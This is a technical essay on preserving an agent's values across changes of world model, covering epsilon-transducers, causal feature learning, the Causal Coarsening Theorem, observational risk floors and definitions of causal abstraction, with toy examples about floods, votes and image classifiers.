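Baltieri and colleagues define a model between the joint model and the full environment model. This intermediate model predicts observations only under actions the agent might take. They prove that the joint model determines the intermediate model's states, except for one extra state for all other actions. The joint model does not generally determine the states of the full environment model. They conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's experience may describe the agent and its environment together, rather than what the environment would do under actions the agent would not take.

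For value translation, "the smallest predictive model" is therefore not yet a definite target. Two agents with the same environment but different habits share an environment model but may have different joint models. If values depend on what other actions would lead to, the environment model is the one to use. The agent model may also be useful, because people assigning responsibility ask questions such as whether someone would have heeded a warning. Suppose Ben is the agent, and his observations include warning signs. A Ben who would turn back at a sign and a Ben who would carry on belong to different states of the agent model, even if there is no sign on the path today. But building this model requires first picking Ben out as an agent and deciding what he observes.

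### What no action can reveal

The transducer distinguishes Ana's flood from Ben's as long as some action could reveal the difference, however unlikely the agent is to take it. The log in the drawer is therefore enough to keep the two distinct, and so is a witness whom nobody plans to question, provided the modeller has included questioning the witness among the possible inputs.

If no action can reveal the difference between the histories, they merge as they did in the passive model, even if the agent watched Ben open the gate. Comparing histories under all actions keeps the facts the agent could still find out, but not those it once knew and can no longer check.

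An action can also cause the loss. If somebody burns the log, and the ashes are the same whichever name was on the page, the histories merge at that moment. Ben has a good reason to burn the log, and once it is burned, nothing in the agent's values would count against billing Ana.

The transducer loses omissions in the same way. Suppose the alarm in the game warns people of a fire, and the player is at fault if it fails to press the button after a red light. While the light is red, the transducer records that pressing would sound the alarm. After the round, its state depends only on the new light, so the transducer ends up in the same states whether the player ignored a red light or rightly left the button alone. Judging negligence requires knowing what another action would have led to a moment ago, but the transducer represents only what each action would lead to now.

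Adding a reward signal can make the transducer keep these facts. Rosas and colleagues allow the outcome to include a reward as well as an observation. If the agent receives a reward whenever it bills the right person, the input "bill Ana" yields a reward after Ana's flood and none after Ben's. The two histories then differ in their outputs, so the transducer keeps them in separate states even without a log. This method would preserve almost any value, but it would do so by adding the value to the behaviour that the model has to reproduce. Two agents in the same world with different values would get different transducers, so the target would no longer depend on the world's behaviour alone. The method also presupposes a source outside the model that assigns rewards according to who opened the gate.

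### Running the model backwards

If the problem is that the transducer runs only forward, a natural remedy is to run it in reverse. Rosas and colleagues study this as a way to trace undesirable outcomes in a simulated world back to their origins. An ordinary transducer takes the current state and action and gives probabilities for the output and the next state. A reversible transducer also has a backward rule, which takes the later state and the action and gives probabilities for the output and the earlier state. Applied step by step, the backward rule must give whole sequences of states and outputs the same probabilities as the forward rule does.

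They prove that this is possible exactly when

P(earlier state | later state, all actions) = P(earlier state | later state, the action between them).

Once we know the later state and the action that led to it, no other action, before or after, gives us any more information about the earlier state.

The deck of cards shows how this can fail. Suppose the deck starts in a known order, and the robot moves some cards from top to bottom and then shuffles. The order just before the shuffle depends on how many cards the robot moved. We can't work out that order from the shuffled deck and the fact that the robot shuffled. We would also need the robot's earlier actions, so the condition fails. If we replace shuffling with moving the bottom card to the top, the condition holds. We can undo either action, so the later order and the last action determine the earlier order.

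In that second case we recover the past exactly. But a transducer's reversibility guarantees only correct probabilities for the past, and these may be spread very widely. Rosas and colleagues note that a model with no actions or no memory is always reversible. Even the shuffled deck meets the condition if it starts in a random order, because every order is then equally likely before the shuffle, whatever the robot did. Running this model backwards gives us only a random guess at the earlier order.

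For models that are not reversible, Rosas and colleagues propose retrodictive beliefs, which are the probabilities of the world's state at the start of a record given everything in the record up to now. They work for any transducer. Suppose Ana causes three floods in four and Ben the rest, and the agent did not see who opened the gate. It later opens the drawer and finds Ben's name in a log that is right nine times in ten, whoever opened the gate. The chance that Ben did it rises from 0.25 to

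(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75.

Without the log it would have stayed at 0.25, and the agent would be back to billing Ana every time.

This calculation uses a model with separate states for Ana at the gate and Ben at the gate. The epsilon-transducer of Rosas and colleagues cannot replace that model. Before anything has happened, the only history is the empty one, so the transducer has only one possible starting state, and a retrodictive belief about that state carries no information. The agent also cannot work back from the transducer's present state to a particular flood. If the histories have merged, the present state is compatible with both, and the agent can only go by how often Ana and Ben each open the gate.

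An agent could instead maintain retrodictive beliefs as it goes. Rosas and colleagues give a rule for updating a table of probabilities for each pair of a starting state and a present state. If the agent watches Ben at the gate, the table records this and keeps the record after every trace has gone, which preserves the fact on which the value depends. But the table stores information that is useless for prediction, so the agent gives up the minimality that made the transducer unique. The table also refers to the hidden states of a particular world model. A different model of the same interface would have a different table, and the agent would again have to find a map between the two.

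Even a perfect record of past states isn't enough to determine what caused what. The backward rule gives the probability of earlier states given later ones, but not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose the agent knows that Ana and Ben both opened the gate. To find out whether the field would have flooded without Ana, the agent has to return to the earlier state, keep Ana from the gate and run the model forward again. If the state and the action fully determine the outcome, this gives the right answer, which is that Ben's opening would have flooded the field anyway. If chance plays a part, the second run draws new random outcomes instead of reusing the ones from that day, so it shows what can happen when Ana is kept from the gate, not what would have happened that day without her.

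## When intervention distinguishes more than observation, and when less

Passive prediction can miss distinctions that intervention reveals. In the light-and-button game, for example, the passive model of a player who never presses the button has one state where the transducer has two. But in two fairly general settings, observation separates everything that intervention separates, and some things that intervention does not.

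Which partition is finer matters because a utility function that factors through one partition also factors through every finer one. If all situations in a cell have the same utility, so do all situations in any part of that cell. Therefore, if the observational partition is finer, an agent that reduces its model by passive prediction keeps every value that the interventional partition would have kept.

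### Inputs without hidden causes

Suppose that no hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outputs, and that every input has positive probability after every history. Then a short proof shows that the states of the epsilon-machine for the joint process of inputs and outputs are at least as fine as the transducer's.

Take two histories that share a state of the joint process, so that they give the same probability to every joint future. Call the coming inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and the coming outputs y₁, y₂ and so on. For each history,

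P(y₁ | x₁, history) = P(x₁, y₁ | history) / P(x₁ | history).

The numerator and denominator on the right are the same for both histories, and the denominator is never zero because every input has positive probability, so the left side is the same too. The same division gives the probability of y₂ given x₁, y₁ and x₂, and then of each later output. An output that is impossible after one history is impossible after the other, so those cases also agree. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole output sequence given the whole input sequence. With no hidden common cause, this probability is the same whether the player chose the inputs or somebody imposed them. The two histories therefore give the same output probabilities for every input sequence, and the transducer merges them.

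Dividing once for the whole sequence would not work. If the player reacts to earlier outputs, later inputs carry information about those outputs, and conditioning on all the inputs together would mix that information into the result.

The joint states can be strictly finer, because they also track the player's habits, such as pressing more often in odd rounds than in even ones.

A player who never presses breaks the condition on probabilities. So does the controller that Baltieri and colleagues connect to their hidden bit, because at some points the controller never holds. That is why intervention distinguished more than observation in those cases. Hidden common causes break the other condition, and their effect is less obvious.

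### Bars in an image

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, ask which features of an image cause a behaviour T, such as the firing of a neuron, and which merely accompany it. They start from Shalizi and Crutchfield's way of grouping histories and add hidden common causes and interventions. The observational partition groups images with the same P(T | image). The interventional partition, which they call the causal partition, groups images with the same P(T | do(image)). The intervention changes the pixels but not the hidden causes.

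Their running example has two hidden fair coins. The image contains a vertical bar if the first lands heads and a horizontal bar if the second does. The outcome depends on the horizontal bar and the first coin. The vertical bar doesn't affect the outcome, but it reveals how the first coin landed.

Suppose the outcome has probability 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.4 if the first coin landed heads. Someone who only sees a vertical bar can infer that the coin landed heads and add the full 0.4. Someone who draws the image learns nothing about the coin, so the coin adds 0.2 on average whatever they draw. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with the coin's contribution lowered to 0.3.

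| Bars in the image | Seen, coin adds 0.4 | Drawn, coin adds 0.4 | Seen, coin adds 0.3 | Drawn, coin adds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

When the coin adds 0.4, the two kinds of image with a single bar look alike to an observer, both at 0.5, but drawing them has different effects, 0.3 and 0.7. Observation distinguishes a blank image from one with only a vertical bar, while intervention does not, so neither partition refines the other. When the coin adds 0.3, observation separates all four kinds of image, and intervention separates only those with a horizontal bar from those without. The interventional partition is then a coarsening of the observational one, which means that each of its cells is a union of observational cells.

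### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Chalupka and colleagues prove, roughly, that the case with 0.3 is typical and the case with 0.4 is exceptional. For two images with different effects when drawn to give the same predictions when seen, the model's probabilities must satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Some models do not satisfy it, and when a polynomial equation can fail, its solutions have zero volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area. There are only finitely many pairs of images, so the models in which at least one such pair gives the same predictions also have zero volume. In this sense, the interventional partition coarsens the observational one in almost all models.

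The theorem as Chalupka and colleagues first stated it goes further. It takes the observational partition as fixed and claims that almost all models *with that partition* have an interventional partition that coarsens it. The bars are a counterexample. If the horizontal bar adds *a* to the probability and the coin adds *b*, then fixing an observational partition that puts the two kinds of single-bar image in the same class forces *a* to equal *b*. Drawing one kind rather than the other still changes the probability by *a*, so the interventional partition separates them and does not coarsen the observational one, except in models where the bar has no effect. Fixing the observational partition makes the polynomial equation hold in every model considered, so the argument that its solutions are rare no longer applies.

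Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, give a later form of the theorem, from 2017, which fixes both the interventional partition and the confounding partition. The confounding partition groups images that are equally likely under every setting of the hidden causes. Among models that share both partitions, those that violate the ordering have zero volume. In the bar example, fixing the interventional partition means that *a* is not zero, while *b* can be anything. The ordering fails only if *b* equals *a* or −*a*, which gives two lines in the (*a*, *b*) plane.

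Fixing the confounding partition lets the theorem cover models with a lot of regularity. In the bar example, images with one horizontal bar are equally likely wherever the bar is. Models with such equalities have zero volume in the space of all models, so a theorem about almost all models would not apply to them.

The change also affects how a scientist can use the theorem. The original version was meant to let her draw conclusions about causes from her observations. The later version starts from the causes and describes what she should expect to observe. If she finds that two kinds of image have exactly the same probability, either something makes them alike or the match is a coincidence, and the theorem gives her a reason to dismiss only the coincidence.

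If she does dismiss it, she can save a lot of work. The method of Chalupka and colleagues sorts images into observational cells, experiments on one image from each cell, and assigns the result to the other images in that cell. With 0.3 in the table, four experiments are enough to determine the effects of every image. With 0.4, the method fails without warning. It tests one single-bar image, finds 0.3 or 0.7, and applies that figure to both kinds of single-bar image, so a quarter of all images get the wrong figure.

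When the ordering holds, Chalupka and colleagues also identify the smallest adequate description of an image, which has two variables. One records the image's interventional cell, and the other, which they call the spurious correlate, records which observational cell within it the image belongs to. Together they predict the outcome as well as the full image does, and no description that predicts as well has lower entropy. In the example with 0.3, the two variables take 2 bits, against 1 bit for the interventional cell alone. An agent that could store the extra bit would keep the predictive distinctions and also know which of them matter for action.

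### Ties that are no coincidence

The exceptions' zero volume is reassuring only if nothing makes them likely to arise. Chalupka and colleagues note that their proof is closely related to the faithfulness assumption, which is standard in the study of causal models. Under this assumption, variables that are independent in the data are independent because of the causal structure, not because effects cancel exactly. But systems that people build or evolution tunes are often designed or selected to have effects that cancel.

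Symmetry is the simplest source of ties. If the horizontal bar and the hidden coin reach a neuron through two identical connections, then *a* equals *b*.

An optimised policy can make actions with different effects look equivalent in observational data. Suppose a spillway operator measures the inflow to a reservoir each morning, which is heavy on half of all days and light on the rest. To save water, the operator picks the narrowest opening that keeps the day's flood risk down to the permitted 2 per cent, which is wide on heavy days and narrow on light days. An agent that sees the spillway but not the inflow finds a 2 per cent risk under both settings, so it merges them. Now suppose that a narrow opening on a heavy day would bring a 20 per cent risk, and a wide opening on a light day none. Setting the spillway without regard to inflow then gives a risk of 1 per cent if it is wide and 11 per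 cent if it is narrow. A successor would need to know this difference, but it does not appear in the record because the operator matched the opening to the inflow.

Near ties also matter, and their volume is not zero. If the coin in the bar example adds 0.39, the single-bar images have observed probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, so the exact partition separates them and the theorem's ordering holds. But an observer needs about 20,000 images of each kind before that gap reaches two standard errors. For someone who intervenes by drawing the images, the gap is 0.4, and about a dozen of each kind are enough. An agent that compresses its model from limited observational data will therefore probably lose the distinction, even though the exact partition keeps it.

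The ordering can also hold without helping. A well-designed gate works the same way for anyone, so the field floods with probability 1 whether Ana or Ben opens it, and whether the agent observes the opening or causes it. If the outcome is the flood, both partitions put Ana's and Ben's openings in one cell, so the value about the bill doesn't factor through either partition. In a model with randomly drawn probabilities, the two openings would have slightly different chances of causing a flood, and that difference would keep them in separate cells.

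Inexact partitions also depend on the modeller's choices, which is a problem for anyone who wants a canonical target. Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing the outcome into intervals and comparing the probability of each interval. Two situations can then agree for one choice of intervals and differ for another. In practice the modeller may also choose the number of cells in the partition. When Huang and colleagues sorted participants in an American job-training programme into two groups, the groups depended mostly on age and training, and hardly on education. With three or four groups, education became more important. This is fine for a social scientist's purposes, but the world's behaviour did not determine the number of groups.

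### What watching leaves open

An agent can have a partition fine enough to express a causal fact without knowing what the fact is. In the bar example with the coin adding 0.3, even an agent that has watched long enough to know the observed probabilities exactly does not know which bars are causes. Four models give the same observations: the horizontal bar is a cause and the vertical one only reveals a hidden coin, the vertical bar is a cause and the horizontal one only reveals a hidden coin, both bars are causes, or both only reveal coins.

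| Bars in the image | Seen | Drawn, if only the horizontal bar is a cause | Drawn, if only the vertical bar is | Drawn, if both are | Drawn, if neither is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

In every column the interventional partition coarsens the observational one, as we expect from the theorem, but depending on the column it has two cells, a different two cells, four cells or one. If the agent's old model already contained the right column, the agent can attach that column's figures to the observational cells and lose nothing, but otherwise it cannot learn them from observation alone.

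This is a case of the general result of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, that observational data almost never determine the answers to all interventional questions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, put a number on the damage. They define a model's interventional risk as the share of the allowed interventions for which it gives the wrong answer. Suppose two models fit everything a passive learner could see, but give different answers to 30 per cent of the interventions. Whatever model the learner settles on, each of those answers must clash with one of the two. Its shares of wrong answers under the two models therefore add up to at least 30 per cent, and if the worse one is true, the learner is wrong on at least 15 per cent. Their observational floor theorem states this in general. For any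 learner, the worst-case expected risk is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. (The argument is short enough to check by hand, which is welcome, since Khanzadeh and colleagues say that they used generative AI as an aid with the mathematics.)

More data lower the floor only if they include new situations. If some combination of causes never occurs without intervention, two models can predict different effects of that combination, and further observation will never lower the floor. For example, Barnett and Crutchfield's channel never received a 0 after an odd number of 1s.

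### Digits in red and green

Khanzadeh and colleagues show the effect in small image classifiers. Each image contains three handwritten digits, and digits of 5 or more count as large. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two if it is small and the right if it is large. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every label right using either the digits' shapes or their colors alone.

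Ordinary convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited single digits, which can separate ink from size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26 per cent of the edits, because they had learned the rule about ink. In a further run, one digit in ten had a random hue, so the data included some mismatches, and the rate fell to 3 per cent as the training set grew. As in the button game, a little random variation in the inputs fixed most of the problem.

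The original data contain no evidence that the rule about ink is a mistake. It is wrong only because the designers cared about shape. An agent that valued "large digits" would have the same problem when it moved to a new model, because a variable that tracked redness would match its old variable in every image it had seen.

Khanzadeh and colleagues use interventions to find out which rule a network follows. They start with every candidate model that fits the observations, run an intervention on which the candidates disagree, discard those that predicted the wrong result, and repeat. They limit some measure of each intervention, such as the size of a change in hue, and stop when no allowed intervention within that limit can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate then agrees with it on all allowed interventions within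 the limit, including those they did not run.

The test covered 18 networks and ten images for each. For simplicity, every network processed each digit separately and summarised it in a single number before combining the numbers. A candidate model had to specify 72 such numbers for an image, and observing 3,000 images left 69 of them free or only loosely bounded. The procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average to certify that the remaining candidates agreed with the network to within 0.05 in output probability. Choosing interventions at random with the same stopping rule required about eight times as many. In all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates, the certificate was correct for every allowed intervention.

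The guarantee depends on that condition. In three of the networks, the pointer digit also reached the output by a second, separate route, so changing the network's usual summary of the pointer had no effect. Every candidate wrongly predicted that it would. The procedure looks only for interventions on which the candidates' predictions differ, so it could miss this shared error. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on the summary itself and raised the cost limit, 97 per cent of the runs on these networks ended in a false certificate. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. An agent searching for the right causal reading of its new model therefore has reason to run some experiments even when it thinks it already knows the results.

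### Agents that cope with change

A passive learner cannot get below the floor except by luck, so an agent that does well after every kind of change in its environment must have obtained causal knowledge from somewhere. Richens and Everitt's theorem makes this precise. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable to a value or changes its values by a fixed rule, or a random mixture of such interventions. If the agent's decisions are optimal after every shift, then for almost all environments those decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. An agent whose losses stay within a small bound must have learned an approximation to the same model.

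The barometer example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose that covering a roof carries a loss of 1, and a storm over an uncovered roof carries a loss of 2, so the optimal agent covers the roof whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.5. Now somebody forces the mercury down. If low mercury only indicates low pressure, the chance of a storm is 0.24, and the agent leaves the roof uncovered. If low mercury causes storms, the chance is 0.8, and the agent covers it. The optimal agent's choice after this shift therefore distinguishes between two causal models that observation could not tell apart.

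An observer can also recover the number 0.24 from mixtures of shifts. Suppose we force the mercury down as before and force a storm with probability *q*. The chance of a storm is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.24, which passes 0.5 when *q* is about 0.34. An observer who knows the two costs and sees the agent start to cover the roof at that value of *q* can solve for 0.24.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Apart from the decision itself, the agent's utility must depend only on variables that the decision does not affect. Covering a roof meets this condition because it does not change the weather. Opening a reservoir gate violates it because the gate releases water that floods the field. The best decision must also vary between shifts, or an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. And the agent must respond optimally to interventions on every relevant variable, which is more than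 anyone could test. Here too, "almost all environments" excludes exact ties.

The result is compatible with the observational floor because it concerns what a robust agent must know, not how the agent learned it. It covers only facts about interventions, though, not facts about what would have happened in a particular case.

### Coarsening for a purpose

Exact agreement may be the wrong standard for a reduction meant for practical use. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that the method of Chalupka and colleagues sometimes merges situations that are better kept apart for practical purposes, and sometimes separates ones that are better merged. They propose a pragmatic version that takes the agent's utilities into account.

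Two states of the sky that bring a storm with probabilities 0.65 and 0.7 fall into different interventional cells, although the roof's owner should cover it in either case. Conversely, two ways of draining a reservoir might share a cell because they leave the field with the same risk of flooding, although one of them washes away a road.

One simple rule of this kind merges two situations whenever the same action is best in both. This can greatly shrink a model, but it preserves decisions and not utilities. With an uncovered roof, storm chances of 0.1 and 0.3 give expected losses of 0.2 and 0.6, but the rule merges them because the owner should leave the roof uncovered in both cases. The partition also depends on the exact utilities. If the damage from a storm falls from 2 to 1.5, the owner should cover the roof only when the chance of a storm is above two thirds. The rule then separates 0.65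 from 0.7, which it merged when the damage was 2.

Kinney and Watson's proposal has a more basic problem as a target for translation, because it requires a utility function on the new model, which is what the agent is trying to obtain. The agent can still coarsen its old model relative to its utility function there, and this is a sensible way to find out which distinctions the new model will need to express. Even if it could coarsen the new model in the same way, two agents with different values would end up with different reduced models of the same world, as happened when the reward became part of the transducer's output.

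The agent could try to remove this dependence by requiring agreement under every utility function. Suppose it knows only that its values concern some outcome T. Two interventions have the same expected utility under every function of T exactly when they give T the same probabilities, because a function worth 1 for one value of T and 0 for the rest has an expected utility equal to that value's probability. The requirement therefore gives the interventional partition for T again. The agent no longer has to specify how much it values each outcome, but it still has to specify T. Ana's opening the gate and Ben's opening it share a cell if T is the flood, but not if T also includes who operated the lever.

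## Mapping a causal model onto a coarser one

The interventional partition simplifies the causes of one chosen outcome. In a world model many variables affect one another, so an agent that wants a smaller model has to simplify causes and effects together. Causal abstraction sets a standard for doing this, using a map from the states of a detailed causal model to the states of a coarser one. The coarser model is an abstraction of the detailed one if it meets the commuting condition. This requires that intervening in the detailed model and then applying the map always gives the same result as simplifying the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarser model.

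Suppose Ana and Ben now vote on whether to open the reservoir gate, and each independently votes yes with probability 1/2. The detailed model has a variable for each vote (1 for yes, 0 for no) and one for the gate. The coarser model replaces the two votes with their total, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The table gives the result of every pair of votes under two possible rules.

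| Ana | Ben | Total | Gate, if it needs two yes votes | Gate, if Ana decides ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Open | Open |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Shut | Open |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Shut | Shut |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Shut | Shut |

Under the first rule, if an intervention makes Ana vote yes and Ben vote no, the gate stays shut and the votes add up to 1. Translating the intervention first gives do(total = 1), and the gate stays shut in the coarser model too. The other rows also agree, so the condition holds. Under the second rule it fails, because the two middle rows both become do(total = 1) but the gate opens in only one of them. No equation for the gate in terms of the total is right for both. An observer who recorded only totals would find the gate open on half of the days with a total of 1 and might conclude that setting the total to 1 opens the gate with probability 0.5, but no way of fixing the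 two votes gives that probability.

Under either rule, no setting of the total matches an intervention on a single vote. For example, making Ana vote yes leaves the total at 1 or 2, depending on Ben's vote. Definitions of abstraction therefore specify a set of allowed interventions, which here could be those that set both votes or neither.

De Blanc's test for a translation also compared two routes, and causal abstraction is an exact version of it for causal models. Let τ map the states of the agent's new, detailed model to those of its old, coarser one, and let ω(i) be the simplified form of intervention i. If U is the old utility function, then

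expected U∘τ after i in the new model = expected U after ω(i) in the old model,

because the commuting condition makes the two distributions over old states equal. An agent whose old model is a causal abstraction of its new one can therefore use U∘τ and rank every allowed intervention as before. This needs no reduction to a smallest form, but it does need a τ, and the agent has to know that it has the right one.

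### Stricter and stricter definitions

In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues gave the first general definition of a mapping from one causal model to a coarser one, which they called an exact transformation. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) restates this definition and then tightens it in steps. An exact transformation has a map τ on states and a map ω on interventions. After every allowed intervention i, the detailed model's distribution, passed through τ, must equal the coarse model's distribution after ω(i). In the paper's example, 99 voters in three groups respond to two advertisements, and the coarse model keeps only each group's number of yes votes and the winner. This coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one as long as the allowed interventions change the advertisements and not individual votes.

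The first defect is that well-chosen probabilities can make unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. Take a model of the weather and a model of an election, allow no interventions in either, and suppose each is certain to be in one particular state. If τ sends every weather state to the certain election state, and a second map does the reverse, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern's repair, the *uniform transformation*, requires the relation to hold whatever probabilities the detailed model's background conditions have. They prove that, for a countable set of interventions, this is equivalent to the existence of a map from the detailed model's background conditions to the coarser model's such that, for every background condition and intervention, applying τ to the detailed model's outcome gives the coarser model's outcome.

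A second defect comes from choosing ω freely. In one model, a wire makes a second barometer copy the first, and the only allowed interventions set the first. In another, the barometers are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same reading. If ω pairs these interventions and τ leaves every state unchanged, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though setting the first barometer changes the second only in the model with the wire.

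A *τ-abstraction* removes this freedom by deriving ω from τ. Each intervention allows certain detailed states, and its coarse version must allow exactly the coarse states that τ maps them to. If no coarse intervention meets this condition, the detailed intervention has no translation. For example, making Ana vote yes has no translation, because it allows totals of 1 and 2 but not 0. A τ-abstraction also requires every coarse state to come from some detailed state. Otherwise the coarse model could contain a master switch that is always on, with arbitrary rules for what happens when it is off.

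The modeller can still avoid awkward cases by allowing few interventions. A *strong abstraction* prevents this because it must permit every intervention on the coarse model and pass the test for every detailed intervention that has a translation. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a mass, a velocity and a height, and a coarse model that keeps only its kinetic and potential energy. After the mass is set, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, so setting the mass translates to doing nothing. But doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction. It is a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set all three quantities or none. By the same reasoning, a variable that a strong abstraction leaves out entirely must have no effect on anything it keeps.

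A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction that also specifies which detailed variables make up each coarse one. It sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters and computes each coarse variable from its own cluster. One cluster may be left over. The vote total meets this definition when the gate needs two yes votes. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive if they meet a few technical conditions.

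All these definitions require exact agreement, which real coarse models rarely achieve. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the account to coarse models that are only roughly right, such as the ideal gas law or a model of El Niño built from wind and sea temperatures. Suppose a tied vote opens the gate with probability 0.52 if the yes was Ana's and 0.48 if it was Ben's. A coarse model that assigns probability 0.5 to the gate opening when the total is 1 is wrong by 0.02 either way, but it would be wrong by 0.5 if Ana had the casting vote.

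Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, note that some researchers score an approximate abstraction by its worst error and others by its average error. The average can be small despite a large error that few interventions reveal, as with the rarely pressed button. They also prove that if one model is abstracted into a second, and the second into a third, the overall average error is at most the sum of the average errors of the two steps, provided that the intervention distributions at each level are compatible. An agent that replaces its model twice, with average errors of 0.02 and 0.03, would then have an overall average error of at most 0.05.

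Researchers still do not agree on which of these definitions suits which situation (Lorenz and Tull, 2026). *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) finds that proposals differ on whether a map may ignore detailed variables and whether it must preserve the direction of causal arrows. Some allow the coarse model to drop or even reverse arrows. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull offer a common framework in which each model comes with a list of queries, such as the effects of particular interventions. An abstraction must give the same result whether one translates to the coarse model before or after answering a query. Exact transformations and constructive abstractions are both special cases.

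Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each mechanism of the coarse model must correspond to a particular combination of mechanisms in the detailed model. It is not enough for the two models to agree on the effects of interventions. They leave open how many typical abstractions would qualify.

### Why abstraction does not supply a canonical target

Causal abstraction is a relation between two given models, and it does not construct the second from the first. When the gate needs two yes votes, and the allowed interventions set both votes or neither, the voting model has at least four abstractions:

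- itself
- the model with the total
- a model that records only whether both voted yes
- a model with a single state, in which no two results can differ

Of the four, strong abstraction excludes only the third. Making Ana vote yes leaves both answers to "did both vote yes?" possible, so it translates to doing nothing in the coarser model, even though it can open the gate.

The single-state model is always the smallest, so looking for "the smallest abstraction" is useful only after specifying what it must preserve. If the model only has to predict whether the gate opens once both votes are set, it can record just whether both voted yes. If it also has to show how divided the vote was, it must record the total. If the agent cares how Ana voted, it needs the original model.

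Once the questions are fixed, we can merge two settings of the votes exactly when every question has the same answer under both. This gives one coarsest partition, as it did for a single outcome in the previous section. The epsilon-transducer is unique for a similar reason. Its definition fixes the questions in advance, whereas in abstraction the modeller has to choose them.

Agreeing on the coarse model does not determine the map to it either. Suppose Ana's gate floods the north field and Ben's gate floods the south field, and the two pairs don't affect each other. A coarse model has one gate and one field, which floods when the gate is open. Two maps make it a constructive abstraction of the detailed model. One keeps Ana's gate and the north field, and the other keeps Ben's gate and the south field. Both satisfy the commuting condition, so an agent that wants "the field" dry could translate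 this into a wish about either field. Two copies of a transducer don't have this ambiguity, because their states match in only one way.

### Whether epsilon-machines are a special case

Méloux and colleagues remark in an appendix that causal abstraction subsumes epsilon-machines. If they are right, the epsilon-machine's uniqueness might also hold within the causal framework. We can test the claim on the Golden Mean process, whose two causal states are A (the last symbol was 1) and B (the last symbol was 0).

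In the first model, the entire history is a variable that causes the next symbol. Setting the history to any sequence that ends in 1 gives even odds for the next symbol, and so does setting the causal state to A. The odds also match for every other history and its causal state, so the epsilon-machine is an exact transformation of this model. This holds for any process, because all histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future.

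The claim is right to that extent, but its implications are limited. The wasteful model that stores the last two symbols passes the same test, so the definition of abstraction gives no reason to prefer the epsilon-machine. The minimality and uniqueness theorems still have to come from computational mechanics.

The epsilon-machine can also fail the stricter definitions. Suppose a fair coin decides the next symbol. After 01, heads gives 1 and tails gives 0. After 11, heads gives 0 and tails gives 1. Both histories give the same probabilities for the next symbol, so the epsilon-machine assigns them to the same state, A. But on any particular toss, the two histories lead to opposite symbols, while the coarse model has only one result for do(state = A). The coarse model therefore matches the probabilities but not the result of every toss, so the epsilon-machine is not a τ-abstraction of this model.

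Finally, the test assumed that setting the history has the same effect as observing it. In the barometer example, if somebody forces the mercury down, the true chance of a storm is 0.24, but the epsilon-machine, read as a causal model, gives 0.8. It is an abstraction of the real weather only if the allowed interventions exclude those on the barometer.

### Maps that can find any algorithm in any network

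Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The network is the detailed model and the algorithm is the coarse one. They run the network on two inputs, take the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, and copy that part from the second run into the first. They then check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. Because a network may spread a variable over many neurons, they apply an invertible map to each layer's state before the replacement and undo the map afterward.

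Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be anything, the test is nearly empty. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, as far as swaps of this kind can show:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always lead to different internal states, at every layer.
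3. At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, a swap can produce a combination that no single input would produce. The network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine where the map should send this combination, so the map can send it to any state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, like a lookup table, and the network only has to supply distinct states to look up.

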